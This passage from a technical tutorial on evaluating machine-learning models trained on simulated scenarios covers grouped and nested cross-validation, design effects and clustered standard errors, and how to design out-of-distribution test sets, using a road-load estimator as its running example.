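|---|---|---|
| General relation | 1.96 | 2.05 |
| Most similar road | 1.03 | 3.02 |

The second estimator scores much better than the first under random validation, but its error on new roads is almost 50% higher. Tuning with random validation can likewise lead the developer to choose deeper trees, fewer neighbours or longer training than is best for new roads.

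Testing on unseen scenarios doesn't prevent a poor choice of model settings if the validation data come from the training scenarios. Ethier and Châteauvert held out whole cities for testing, but validated their network on a random fifth of the measurements from the training cities. They repeated the training 20 times with new random splits and starting weights, and the standard deviation of the test error never exceeded 2% of its median. The random split therefore had little effect on the test error, but validating on a separate city might still have led to different settings.

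In *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025) compared random folds with leave-one-group-out on seven datasets of recorded sensor signals, using the same number of folds for both. Their groups included four motor loads in one dataset and four devices in another. They tested 70 classical combinations of feature extraction, feature selection and classification methods, along with four types of neural network. All the models had high accuracy on random folds, which gave little reason to prefer one over another. Accuracy fell considerably when they held out whole groups, and the classical methods then did better than the networks on four of the seven datasets.

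### A benchmark where the validation set changed the ranking

The best-known evidence on this choice, from 2020, complicates the advice. It concerns domain generalisation, where a model trains on several datasets for the same task, called domains, and has to work on an unseen one. The domains might be photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine training algorithms on seven image datasets. For each algorithm and test domain they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They then selected the best hyperparameters in three ways:

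- by accuracy on a random 20% of each training domain
- by leaving out one training domain at a time
- by accuracy on samples from the test domain itself, which they call an oracle because a real developer would not have them.

The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent, with the rank among the nine algorithms in brackets. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training on all the domains together. CORAL and MMD push the network towards features with similar distributions in every domain, and IRM pushes it towards features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

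| Algorithm | Random samples of training domains | Leave one training domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 (3rd) | 63.8 (4th) | 68.9 (6th) |
| CORAL | 67.2 (1st) | 63.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (joint 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8 (joint 4th) | 64.7 (1st) | 69.4 (1st) |
| IRM | 66.0 (8th) | 62.9 (6th) | 69.2 (2nd) |

Changing only the selection method moves IRM from eighth place to second. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters. The ranks exaggerate the differences, though, since no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection methods.

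Leaving out whole domains, as scenario-level validation does, selected worse hyperparameters than validating on random samples. ERM's test accuracy was 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 67.0% with random samples. About four fifths of that gap comes from one synthetic dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between an image and its label changes from domain to domain. ERM scored 34.2% there with leave-one-domain-out selection and 52.0% with random samples. On the other six datasets, it averaged 68.7% and 69.5%, respectively.

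Colored MNIST has only three domains, so setting aside one for testing and another for validation leaves each candidate a single domain to train on. The best settings for training on one domain may be poor for training on two. Leave-one-domain-out validation also assumes that the domains are drawn from a common distribution, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out. Simulated roads meet this assumption by construction, but photographs and cartoons hardly do. The images in these benchmarks are also mostly separate pictures, so memorising the training data helps less on a random validation sample than it would with neighbouring windows from one drive.

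The result is therefore a reason for caution when there are three or four very different scenarios, but it is weaker evidence about a generator that can supply dozens of similar ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard random samples as the right method. The oracle chose hyperparameters that were about two points better, so both practical methods may have room for improvement.

### Nested grouped cross-validation

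Validating on whole roads helps the developer choose a better model, but the chosen model's validation score is still too favourable because some of its lead over the other candidates is luck. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 50 models that all have a true accuracy of 86%. If each is tested on an independent set of 200 cases, the best score will be 91.2% on average. When the cases are windows from a handful of roads, the scores are noisier, and the best one can be even further from the model's true accuracy.

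Nested cross-validation keeps the choice separate from the final score by running one cross-validation inside another. With the 25 roads and 20 candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Hold out one of five outer folds, which contains five roads.
2. Divide the other 20 roads into four inner folds of five. Train each candidate on 15 roads, score it on the remaining five, and rotate.
3. Take the candidate with the lowest average inner error and retrain it on all 20 roads.
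4. Use this model once, to predict the five roads in the outer fold.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and combine the outer predictions.

The number of models to train is

K_outer × (K_inner × candidates + 1) = 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405.

The 1 stands for the retraining in step 3. The total grows quickly with the number of candidates. Five hyperparameters with four values each make 1,024 combinations. With ten outer and five inner folds, Baygin and colleagues calculate that testing them all requires 51,210 fits. Trying 100 random combinations instead requires 5,010 fits.

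The outer and inner folds both have to keep all data from the same road together. If only the outer folds do, the final score is still valid, but it measures a procedure that tends to select models that memorise roads. All preprocessing also has to stay inside the inner folds.

The search may select different hyperparameters across the five outer folds. The combined score therefore applies to the whole procedure of searching and training, and frequent changes in the selection suggest that the data can't clearly separate the candidates. To get a model for use, the developer repeats the search on all 25 roads, which takes another 101 fits with five folds.

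A developer who still has the generator can usually avoid the outer loop. Baygin and colleagues say that nesting adds little when there is a large enough untouched test set, and the developer can create one by simulating new roads. The developer tunes on the original 25 roads with ordinary grouped cross-validation, trains the chosen model, and tests it once on the new roads. That takes 101 fits. If the result prompts changes to the model, the next test needs another set of new roads.

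### A dataset built for leave-one-group-out testing

Recorded data is harder to extend than synthetic data, so its groups need to be planned before the measurements begin. Schnur, Goodarzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Machine Learning Dataset of Artificial Inner Ring Damage*, which is for detecting damage in roller bearings from vibration. They measured three bearings in four mounting positions, and repeated the series three times to include the effect of remounting the sensor. In each configuration they varied the load and the speed. They measured every bearing first undamaged and then with a small cut milled into its inner ring. The dataset has 1,151 one-minute recordings.

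Every bearing and every position has both healthy and damaged examples, so holding out any bearing or position leaves both classes on each side of the split. Schnur and colleagues ordered the measurements so that load and speed would not rise or fall steadily with time, because a model could otherwise mistake gradual drift for an effect of load.

One example split holds out one of the four positions for testing and rotates the other three, using two for training and one for validation. With 20 candidate settings, this takes 3 × 20 + 1 = 61 fits, including a final fit with the chosen setting. Rotating the test position as well would make the design fully nested and take 4 × 61 = 244 fits.

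The precaution appears justified, because the features of undamaged bearings clustered by mounting position and, to a lesser extent, by bearing. An earlier study of the same data still detected damage in positions left out of training with an error of 4.3%, at one speed (969 revolutions per minute) and three of the load levels. That error measures generalisation only to new positions, because all three bearings, each with its own cut, can appear in the training positions.

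Holding out a bearing instead would test for that, but would give only three separate results. Testing a new bearing in a new position is harder still, because testing on one of the twelve combinations of bearing and position rules out the five others that share its bearing or position, leaving only six for training.

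## How many test scenarios a reliable score needs

The 250 test windows in the running example come from only five roads, so they are not 250 independent tests. If the load estimator handles the bumps on one road badly, most of that road's 50 windows will have high losses, so the windows after the first few add little information.

### The design effect

Suppose the test set has G scenarios with m samples each, and let σ² be the variance of the loss on a single sample. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation of these losses, the share of their variance that lies between scenarios. The average loss then has variance

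(σ² / Gm) × [1 + (m - 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for Gm independent samples. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which accounts for each sample's correlation with the m - 1 others from its scenario. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same variance.

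With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 250 windows are therefore equivalent to 250/25.5, or about 10, independent windows, and the standard error of the average loss is about five times larger than it would be if all 250 were independent.

Longer drives on the same roads would hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches G/ρ = 5/0.5 = 10 as m grows. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a medical tutorial, gives an example of this limit. Estimating a percentage to within 10 points from 14 clusters requires 51 people per cluster if ρ is 0.10, but no cluster size is large enough if ρ is 0.15.

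Generated benchmarks can come close to the limit. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the 6,690 multiple-choice questions in *DiagnosticIQ* from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment. They estimated the effective sample size at about 130, which implies a design effect of about 51. The top three language models scored within one point of each other, and statistical tests that treated each rule as the unit could not distinguish them.

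The developer has to compute ρ from the losses, not the outcomes. The peak tyre loads in the running example have an intraclass correlation of 0.75, but a model that predicted the differences between roads perfectly would have uncorrelated losses. The value of ρ also depends on the choice of loss. For the estimator that uses only the general relation between acceleration and load, the errors have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the squared errors have an intraclass correlation of 0.5² = 0.25. The design effect is then 13.25, so the 250 windows provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

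When scenarios differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average size for m. This is reasonable when sizes differ moderately, but it understates the design effect when a few scenarios supply most of the samples.

### GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench

Qiu measured how much a benchmark score varies when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources. In the GSM-Symbolic experiment, a small mathematical language model made 16 attempts at each problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from the pool, keeping the mix of difficulty levels fixed, and compared the model's score on each draw with its score on the whole pool.

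The coverage of a confidence interval is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. The table shows the coverage of ordinary intervals, which treat the 100 problems as independent, and of intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
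|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the standard deviation more than tripled. With ten templates, the intervals missed the true score about half the time. Two models' scores on ten-template subsets could differ by 10 points by chance.

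Templates explain about three quarters of the variance in success between problems (ρ = 0.74). With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.66, so the score's standard deviation should be √7.66 = 2.77 times as large as with one problem per template. On data Qiu did not use to estimate ρ, it was 3.52 times as large.

The gap arises because the textbook formula is meant for an unlimited supply of templates. Qiu's draws of 100 templates used up a large part of a limited pool, so they overlapped heavily and their scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. Correcting for the pool's size raised the prediction to 3.49. This correction doesn't apply when a developer wants to know about all the roads a generator can produce, because that supply is practically unlimited.

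SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The repository explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. The score's standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Even when all 40 tasks came from one repository, ordinary confidence intervals had 83% coverage. But a small ρ can still matter when groups are large. With ρ = 0.034 and 1,000 samples per scenario, the design effect is about 35.

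### What a good fit does not prove

An accurate prediction from the formula doesn't show that shared sources cause the extra variance. Qiu demonstrated this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no source labels. Qiu grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty and drew all the problems from 12 combinations at a time. With each combination treated as a source, the formula predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times that of a fixed mix, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

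The scores varied because some draws had harder problems than others. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulties fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The formula applies whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason.

The same can happen with the roads if rough ones have higher losses. The developer should fix the number of test roads in each roughness class and compute ρ within the classes. On SWE-bench, adjusting for task difficulty lowered the typical share of variance that lies between repositories from 3.4% to 1.2%.

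### Clustered standard errors

A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a score over repeated experiments. The clustered version allows any pattern of correlation within a scenario but assumes that scenarios are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that amounts to the following steps:

1. Compute the average loss over all N test samples.
2. Subtract it from each sample's loss.
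3. Add up these differences within each scenario.
4. Square the scenario totals, add them, take the square root and divide by N.

If the losses within a scenario tend to be high or low together, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.44.

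Suppose the load estimator's average squared errors on the five test roads are 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4 and 4.1, with a mean of 2.06. If the squared errors on single windows have a standard deviation of 2.8, the ordinary standard error is 2.8/√250 = 0.18, and the 95% interval is about 1.7 to 2.4. The clustered standard error is 0.51.

This is still slightly too small, because the average comes from the same five roads. The usual correction multiplies it by √(G/(G - 1)), giving 0.57. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, also describe the common practice of replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution with G - 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five roads. The interval then runs from about 0.5 to 3.6, so the test gives little information about the error on new roads.

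Comparing two models on the same roads can be much more precise. Miller recommends taking the difference in loss on each sample and clustering those differences. If a second estimator's errors on the five roads are lower by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the average improvement is 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.50. Five roads are enough to show that the second estimator is better, but too few to show how good either one is.

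### Resampling whole scenarios

The scenario bootstrap imitates a repetition of the experiment by drawing new test sets from the existing one:

1. Draw G scenarios at random from the G test scenarios, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the samples of each chosen scenario, twice if it came up twice.
3. Compute the score.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

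Resampling whole scenarios works for scores such as R^2 or a median, which have no simple formula for the standard error. Resampling individual windows would break up the scenarios and give an interval about as narrow as the ordinary one, which treats windows as independent.

### Why both methods fail with two to five scenarios

Both methods estimate the variance between scenarios from the test scenarios. With two roads, that estimate depends only on the difference between their two scores. If the scores happen to be similar, the interval will be very narrow, even if the true value is far outside it.

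If scenario averages are normally distributed and all scenarios are the same size, we can calculate how often intervals built from Miller's standard error and a multiplier of 1.96 contain the true value. Under these assumptions, using the t multiplier together with the √(G/(G - 1)) correction, where G is the number of scenarios, restores 95% coverage but makes the intervals wide.

| Test scenarios | Coverage with a multiplier of 1.96 | t multiplier | Approximate half-width of the t interval, in standard deviations of the scenario averages |
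|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The bootstrap has the same weakness. With two roads, every resampled score lies between the two road averages, and the true value lies outside that range half the time if the averages are symmetrically distributed. On SWE-bench, the intervals from Qiu's repository bootstrap contained the true value 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one. The single-repository intervals failed because resampling one repository always gives the same score.

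Real scenario averages often don't fit the table's assumptions well. For example, squared errors are skewed because a few roads have very large ones. MacKinnon and colleagues found no safe minimum number of clusters. The common clustered method is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but it can fail with 200 if one or a few are much larger than the rest. They would treat 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones as effectively 5 clusters.

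Better variance formulas do not remove the problem. In *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, Pesaran and Xie (2026) developed a formula for regression models that greatly reduces the downward bias of clustered variances. But when it is used to compare two kinds of cluster, its accuracy depends on the size of the smaller group, and the estimated variance can be negative if that group has very few clusters. A developer who wants to compare 2 rainy scenarios with 48 dry ones therefore needs more rainy scenarios, and adding dry ones will hardly help.

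### Using pilot data

Data from outside the test set can supply the missing variance. Qiu's method has three steps:

1. Collect losses on several samples from each of a number of other scenarios, and use them to estimate ρ.
2. Compute the ordinary standard error on the test set.
3. Multiply it by √(1 + (m - 1)ρ).

On the more concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, it gave 94% to 95%, even with a single repository. The method didn't work as well when one success in 16 attempts counted as solving the problem, probably in part because the pilot estimated ρ poorly for that score.

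The pilot itself needs enough scenarios. With 6 original questions, Qiu's predictions of the increase in standard deviation ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With 15, they ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high. The pilot and test scenarios must also have no shared ancestry, which Qiu overlooked when first splitting the templates.

The pilot losses for the load estimator should come from roads outside the training set, such as the validation roads, because losses on training roads are usually lower and may vary less. A developer who can simulate 15 pilot roads could often add them to the test set instead. Pilot data are most useful when they already exist, as on SWE-bench, where the results of three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. But ρ also depends on the model, and mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems.

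### Allowing for training seeds

The intervals so far describe one trained model. Training the same network again from a different random seed gives different losses, so a claim about the training method has to allow for both sources of variation. The developer can do this as follows:

1. Train the model with J seeds and test every version on the same I scenarios.
2. Put the average losses in a table with one row per scenario and one column per seed.
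3. Split the variance in the table into a part between scenarios (v_s), a part between seeds (v_t) and a remainder (v_r), using a two-way analysis of variance.
4. Compute the standard error as √(v_s/I + v_t/J + v_r/(IJ)).
5. Multiply it by a t value with degrees of freedom one less than the smaller of I and J.

Shulman used an interval of this kind for the drone experiment. Treating all the cells in the table as independent would repeat the mistake of counting windows.

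Suppose v_s = 1.6, v_t = 0.05 and v_r = 0.1. With 5 roads and 10 seeds, the standard error is 0.57. With 5 roads and 100 seeds, it is still 0.57 to two decimal places, but with 20 roads and 10 seeds it falls to 0.29.

### The spread of cross-validation folds

In the cross-validation example, the squared errors of the five folds average 2.06, with a standard deviation of 0.59. This standard deviation describes how much the result of one five-road test varies. Developers often report such a result as 2.06 ± 0.59, but 0.59 is not the uncertainty of the average over all 25 roads.

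Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.27, but this calculation assumes that the folds are independent. They are dependent because any two of the five models share 15 of their 20 training roads, and each fold's test roads help to train the other four models. *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that errors typically have positive covariances, both within and between folds, which ordinary intervals leave out. In one simulation, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The paper also cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that a single run of cross-validation gives no unbiased estimate of its own variance.

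Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested intervals based on the spread of five folds on more than 1,700 recorded datasets with independent rows. The nominal 95% intervals had about 55% coverage with a multiplier of 1.96 and 70% with a t multiplier. Leaving out the division by √5 raised coverage to about 87%. Roth treated the score on a held-out half of each dataset as the truth, but that score also has sampling error, so actual coverage is probably somewhat higher. Because the data had no groups, the figures don't carry over directly to folds of scenarios.

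Bates and colleagues propose repeating cross-validation within many subsets of the data to estimate the variance. For a developer with the generator, it is simpler to train one model, simulate new test roads and compute a clustered standard error. Once the model is fixed, its average losses on separately drawn roads are independent.

### Dividing a simulation budget

To plan a test, the developer chooses an acceptable half-width h for the 95% interval and solves for the number of scenarios:

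G ≈ (1.96/h)² × σ² × [ρ + (1 - ρ)/m].

If the errors of the load estimator that uses only the general relation are normally distributed, its squared errors have σ² = 8 and ρ = 0.25. With 50 windows per road, it takes about 33 roads to estimate the mean squared error to within 0.5, and about 204 to estimate it to within 0.2, or roughly 10% of its value. Comparing models may take fewer roads, but σ² and ρ then have to be calculated from the differences in loss.

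The remaining choice is how many samples to take from each scenario. Let c_s be the cost of setting up a scenario and c_w the cost of each sample. The budget is then T = G(c_s + m c_w). *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the cluster size that minimises the variance for a fixed budget, which in this notation is

m = √[ (c_s/c_w) × (1 - ρ)/ρ ].

The best m grows only with the square root of the set-up work. Suppose each window takes 1 unit of work, and each new road takes 10 units to build the profile and let the car's motion settle. With ρ = 0.5, the best m is √10, or about 3. The table shows what is possible with 300 units.

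| Windows per road | Roads | Total windows | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 19 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 27 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 33 |
| 3 | 23 | 69 | 35 |
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The exact choice of m matters little near the best value. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a medical paper on repeated measurements, each subject costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The cheapest design takes four measurements per subject and costs 8,400 units in total. Taking three raises the total to 8,640, and taking only one raises it to 12,180.

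Neighbouring windows are more alike than the formula assumes, so short drives are somewhat less informative than the table suggests. Still, 69 windows from 23 roads are far more informative than 250 windows from 5. The t multiplier also falls from 2.78 to 2.07, and together these effects make the 95% interval about two and a half times narrower for the same budget.

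## Designing an out-of-distribution test set with a generator

Splitting the 25 roads by scenario tests a model only on new draws from the training distribution, however many test roads the developer simulates. An out-of-distribution test needs roads that differ from the training roads in a way the developer has chosen.

Collected data rarely let an evaluator choose the test conditions, because the cases of interest may be scarce or missing. For example, in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues describe a test set with only two Black people aged 65 to 80, too few to measure a model's accuracy for that group. They train a generative model on the test data, shift the distribution of one variable by a chosen amount, and use the generator to fill in the other variables. Repeating this for shifts of different sizes gives a curve of performance against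 shift size. A learned generator may be wrong, so they train several and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

A developer with a physics simulator can trace the same curve by changing one setting at a time, for example by multiplying the height of every bump by 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

### Five kinds of new scenario

The table shows five ways of choosing test roads. The speed is 20 metres per second unless stated otherwise.

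| Kind of test | Training roads | Test roads |
|---|---|---|
| New draw | Classes A to E | New profiles from classes A to E |
| Gap | Classes A, B, D and E | Class C |
| Recombination | Classes A to E at 5 m/s; classes A, B, D and E at 20 m/s | Class C at 20 m/s |
| Extrapolation | Classes A to C | Classes D and E |
| New structure | Random profiles only | Profiles with potholes or kerbs |

Only the new draw is in-distribution. The gap test checks whether the model can interpolate to class C, which is left out of training and lies between classes B and D. A model that has learned how load varies with acceleration should predict class C loads well, but one that identifies the class and returns its average load has no average for class C.

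A recombination test set pairs roughness and speed values that each occur in training, but never together. It tests whether the model has learned the separate effects of roughness and speed or has memorised an outcome for each pair.

Extrapolation can introduce physics that the training data lack. A linear model of Ribeiro and Cunha's light car, scaled from their class C result at 40 metres per second, gives a standard deviation of the tyre force at 20 metres per second of about 21% of the static load on class C, 42% on class D and 85% on class E. If the force follows a normal distribution, the tyre would almost never leave the ground on class C, but would leave it about 1% of the time on class D and 12% on class E. Training data from classes A to C would therefore contain almost no windows in which the load drops to zero.

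A road can have an unfamiliar structure even when its spectrum, the usual description of a road, doesn't change. The spectrum of a vertical step falls with the square of the spatial frequency, as in the ISO 8608 formula. An otherwise flat road with a 5 cm kerb, up or down, about every 50 metres has the same average spectrum as a class C road. But the waves that make up the profile align at each kerb and give the car a sharp shock, whereas their phases are unrelated in a random profile.

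Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, proposes reporting several of these tests separately. The models in this field replace slow simulations of gases so thin that the ordinary equations of fluid flow no longer hold. Developers typically simulate a dense grid of parameter values and split the cases at random, so most test cases have near-duplicates in training. Roohi recommends three scores:

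- the interpolation error inside the parameter range
- the extrapolation error, measured by holding out the extreme values of each parameter
- where it applies, the error on a new geometry or configuration.

In models from Roohi's group, extrapolation error was "routinely a factor of several" larger than interpolation error. This is a summary of experience, not a controlled measurement, but it indicates how large a difference a single averaged score could obscure.

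*GeNeRT* (Bian, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar series of tests for a network that predicts how radio signals travel between simulated buildings. The tests cover the region the network was trained on, other regions of the same scenario, and an unseen scenario. In the unseen scenario, its error in predicted signal delay was 4.91 nanoseconds, compared with 32.38 for the best competing method. The network receives the angle at which a ray meets a surface and the surface's material, and does not depend on absolute positions, so a wall in a new street can produce much the same inputs as a wall in a familiar one.

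### When a new setting produces familiar data

A setting can be absent from training without producing unfamiliar data. At speed v, an undulation with spatial frequency n shakes the tyre f = nv times per second. Substituting this into the ISO 8608 formula gives the spectrum of the road's height as the tyre meets it over time:

G(f) = G_d(n0) × n0^2 × v / f^2.

Roughness G_d(n0) and speed v appear only as their product. Since G_d(n0) rises fourfold with each class, driving four times as fast has the same effect as moving up one class. The table gives the product relative to class A at 5 metres per second.

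| Speed | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 20 m/s | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

The recombination test above holds out class C at 20 metres per second. This combination has a value of 64, the same as class D at 5 metres per second, which is in the training set. For a quarter-car model whose tyre touches the road at a single point, the accelerations and loads in the two cases are statistically the same, apart from the limits of the simulated wavelengths. The test set is therefore close to a new draw from the training conditions, unless the model being tested receives the speed as an input. If the developer instead holds out class E at 20 metres per second, the value is four times the largest in training, and the test measures extrapolation instead of recombination.

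Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in practice in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Using three databases of material properties computed from quantum mechanics, they trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. In each of more than 700 tests, they held out every material with a given feature, such as a particular element or crystal symmetry, and trained on the rest.

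Most of these tests were easy. In tests that each left out one chemical element from the Materials Project database, the graph neural network ALIGNN had an R^2 above 0.95 in 85% of cases. Even a simpler model made of decision trees did so in 68%.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent elements. Most models receive properties such as an element's electronegativity and place in the periodic table, so a missing element often lies between familiar ones. A language model that receives only the element's name as text performed worst in most of these tests, although it did well on a random split. Tests that left out a crystal symmetry were even easier. A slight distortion changes a cubic crystal's symmetry class but hardly changes its structure, so removing all cubic crystals leaves many similar ones in the training set.

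The difficult tests were mainly those that left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. The number of remaining training materials did not explain their difficulty, since its rank correlation with performance was only -0.2.

### Measuring distance from the training set

Li and colleagues call a test set statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute has a different distribution from training. They call a test set representationally out-of-distribution if its samples lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's internal representation. All their test sets met the statistical definition, but most consisted mainly of materials inside the training region.

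To locate that region, they took the numbers with which a trained model represents each material and reduced them to two dimensions. They then estimated the density of training materials around each test material z. In its simplest form, the estimate is

density(z) = (1/N) × the sum of K(z - z_i) over the N training materials,

where K is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero. Many nearby training materials give a high density. They counted a test material as outside the training region if its density was below 0.001.

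| Left out of training | Test materials inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Materials with magnesium | 76% |
| Materials with oxygen | 13% |

For oxygen, R^2 was close to 0 on the materials outside the region but above 0.9 on the few inside it. Other researchers had described good predictions for materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models, but the figure of 92% suggests that testing on these materials mostly measures interpolation.

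For the road data, the developer can measure distance in three ways. The settings themselves are the easiest to compare, but the speed example shows that different settings can produce the same data, and the kerbs show that the same spectrum can produce different data. The distance between windows is more informative, and needs a reference:

1. Describe each window by a fixed set of features, such as its strongest frequencies and largest peaks.
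2. Simulate new roads from the training distribution, and find the distance from each of their windows to the nearest training window.
3. Take the distance that 95% of these windows stay below as the threshold.
4. Report the share of out-of-distribution test windows that lie beyond it.

A share near 5% means that the test hardly differs from a new draw. The reference windows must come from new roads, because most windows from the training roads would have an immediate neighbour in training, which would make the threshold too small and ordinary new roads seem unfamiliar.

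A third option is to measure distance in the model's internal representation, as the materials study did, but the measure then differs from model to model. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared fifty trained versions of a model on radar images. The share of test images close to the training data in a model's representation correlated significantly with its accuracy on only one of the datasets, and even there the correlation was only 0.30 to 0.36. This is compatible with the finding of Li and colleagues, who compared materials within one model rather than different models. But it makes the closeness of test data to training data in a model's representation a poor basis for choosing between models.

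Distance also predicts individual errors poorly. Li and colleagues found that average error fell as density rose, with many exceptions. The measure can help describe a test set, but it can't replace running the test.

### A matched control and a solvable task

A higher error on class D roads may mean that the model hasn't learned about such roads, or that their loads are harder to predict for any model. Separating the two takes a second model and a second set of test roads. Suppose the standard deviation of the load is 500 newtons on class C and 1,000 newtons on class D, and the root-mean-square errors are as follows:

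| Training roads | Error on new class C roads | Error on new class D roads |
|---|---|---|
| Classes A to C | 100 N | 260 N |
| Classes A to D, same number of roads and windows | 105 N | 200 N |

The error of the model trained on classes A to C rises by 160 newtons from class C to class D. The second model, which was trained on other class D roads, still has an error of 200 newtons on class D. So about 100 newtons of the rise comes from class D being harder, and about 60 from the first model not having trained on class D roads.

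The class C roads in the test set are the matched control. They should be newly generated and match the class D roads in number, length, speed and vehicle, so that only the roughness differs. Using the same random seeds for both classes matches the roads more closely and lets the developer compare errors pair by pair. This is harmless as long as no training road uses those seeds, because both roads in each pair are in the test set.

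The second model also checks that the task is still solvable. If it had done no better on class D than a constant prediction, the first model's failure there would be little evidence of poor generalisation. A shift can make a task impossible by accident. For example, if the simulated accelerometer can't record more than 20 metres per second squared and a pothole causes 30, the recording is cut off at the limit and the input no longer contains the size of the shock. The labels may also become wrong, for example if the load at a kerb is calculated with a tyre model that assumes a smooth road.

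Some simulators give slightly different results each time they run the same case, which limits how accurate any model can appear. The standard method for thin gases is one example, because it tracks randomly moving particles. Roohi recommends comparing the model's error with the difference between two independent simulations of the same case. If the error is close to that difference, the model has little room to improve, even if its error is larger than on the control.

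### Two published tests and their controls

A recombination test for crack growth shows the value of a simple baseline. *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture* (Koda and Mallikarjunaiah, 2026) uses 6,000 simulations of cracks spreading through a brittle plate. There are 1,000 simulations for each of the six combinations of two kinds of loading and three mathematical rules for how much of the stored energy drives a crack.

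| | Spectral rule | Volumetric-deviatoric rule | Star-convex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | test | training | training |
| Shear | training | training | test |

Both kinds of loading and all three rules occur in training, so only the pairings are new. The model receives the last five images of the plate and predicts the next one. On the held-out combinations, its Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true cracks on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.995. It placed crack tips within 0.12 pixels on average. Koda and Mallikarjunaiah take this to confirm that the model generalises across regimes.

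Koda and Mallikarjunaiah also tested a baseline that copies the previous image and so predicts no crack growth. On 500 predictions for one of the held-out combinations, the baseline had a Dice score of 0.997 and a tip error of 0.067 pixels, compared with 0.995 and 0.117 pixels for the model. Even after 50 steps in which the model's predictions became its next inputs, copying had a Dice score of 0.987 and the model 0.929. Crack tips moved only half a pixel on average over those 50 steps, so the Dice score mainly reflects cracks that already existed. They make a similar point about the rollout, and note that copying can't predict growth or branching.

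The model trained on all 4,000 simulations of the other four combinations, so none were left for a matched control. Its training objective was only about 2% worse on the held-out combinations than on the training data. The new combinations may therefore have been little harder, or the task may be too easy in both cases to show a difference. Scoring only the parts of the plate that crack during a step would be a more demanding test.

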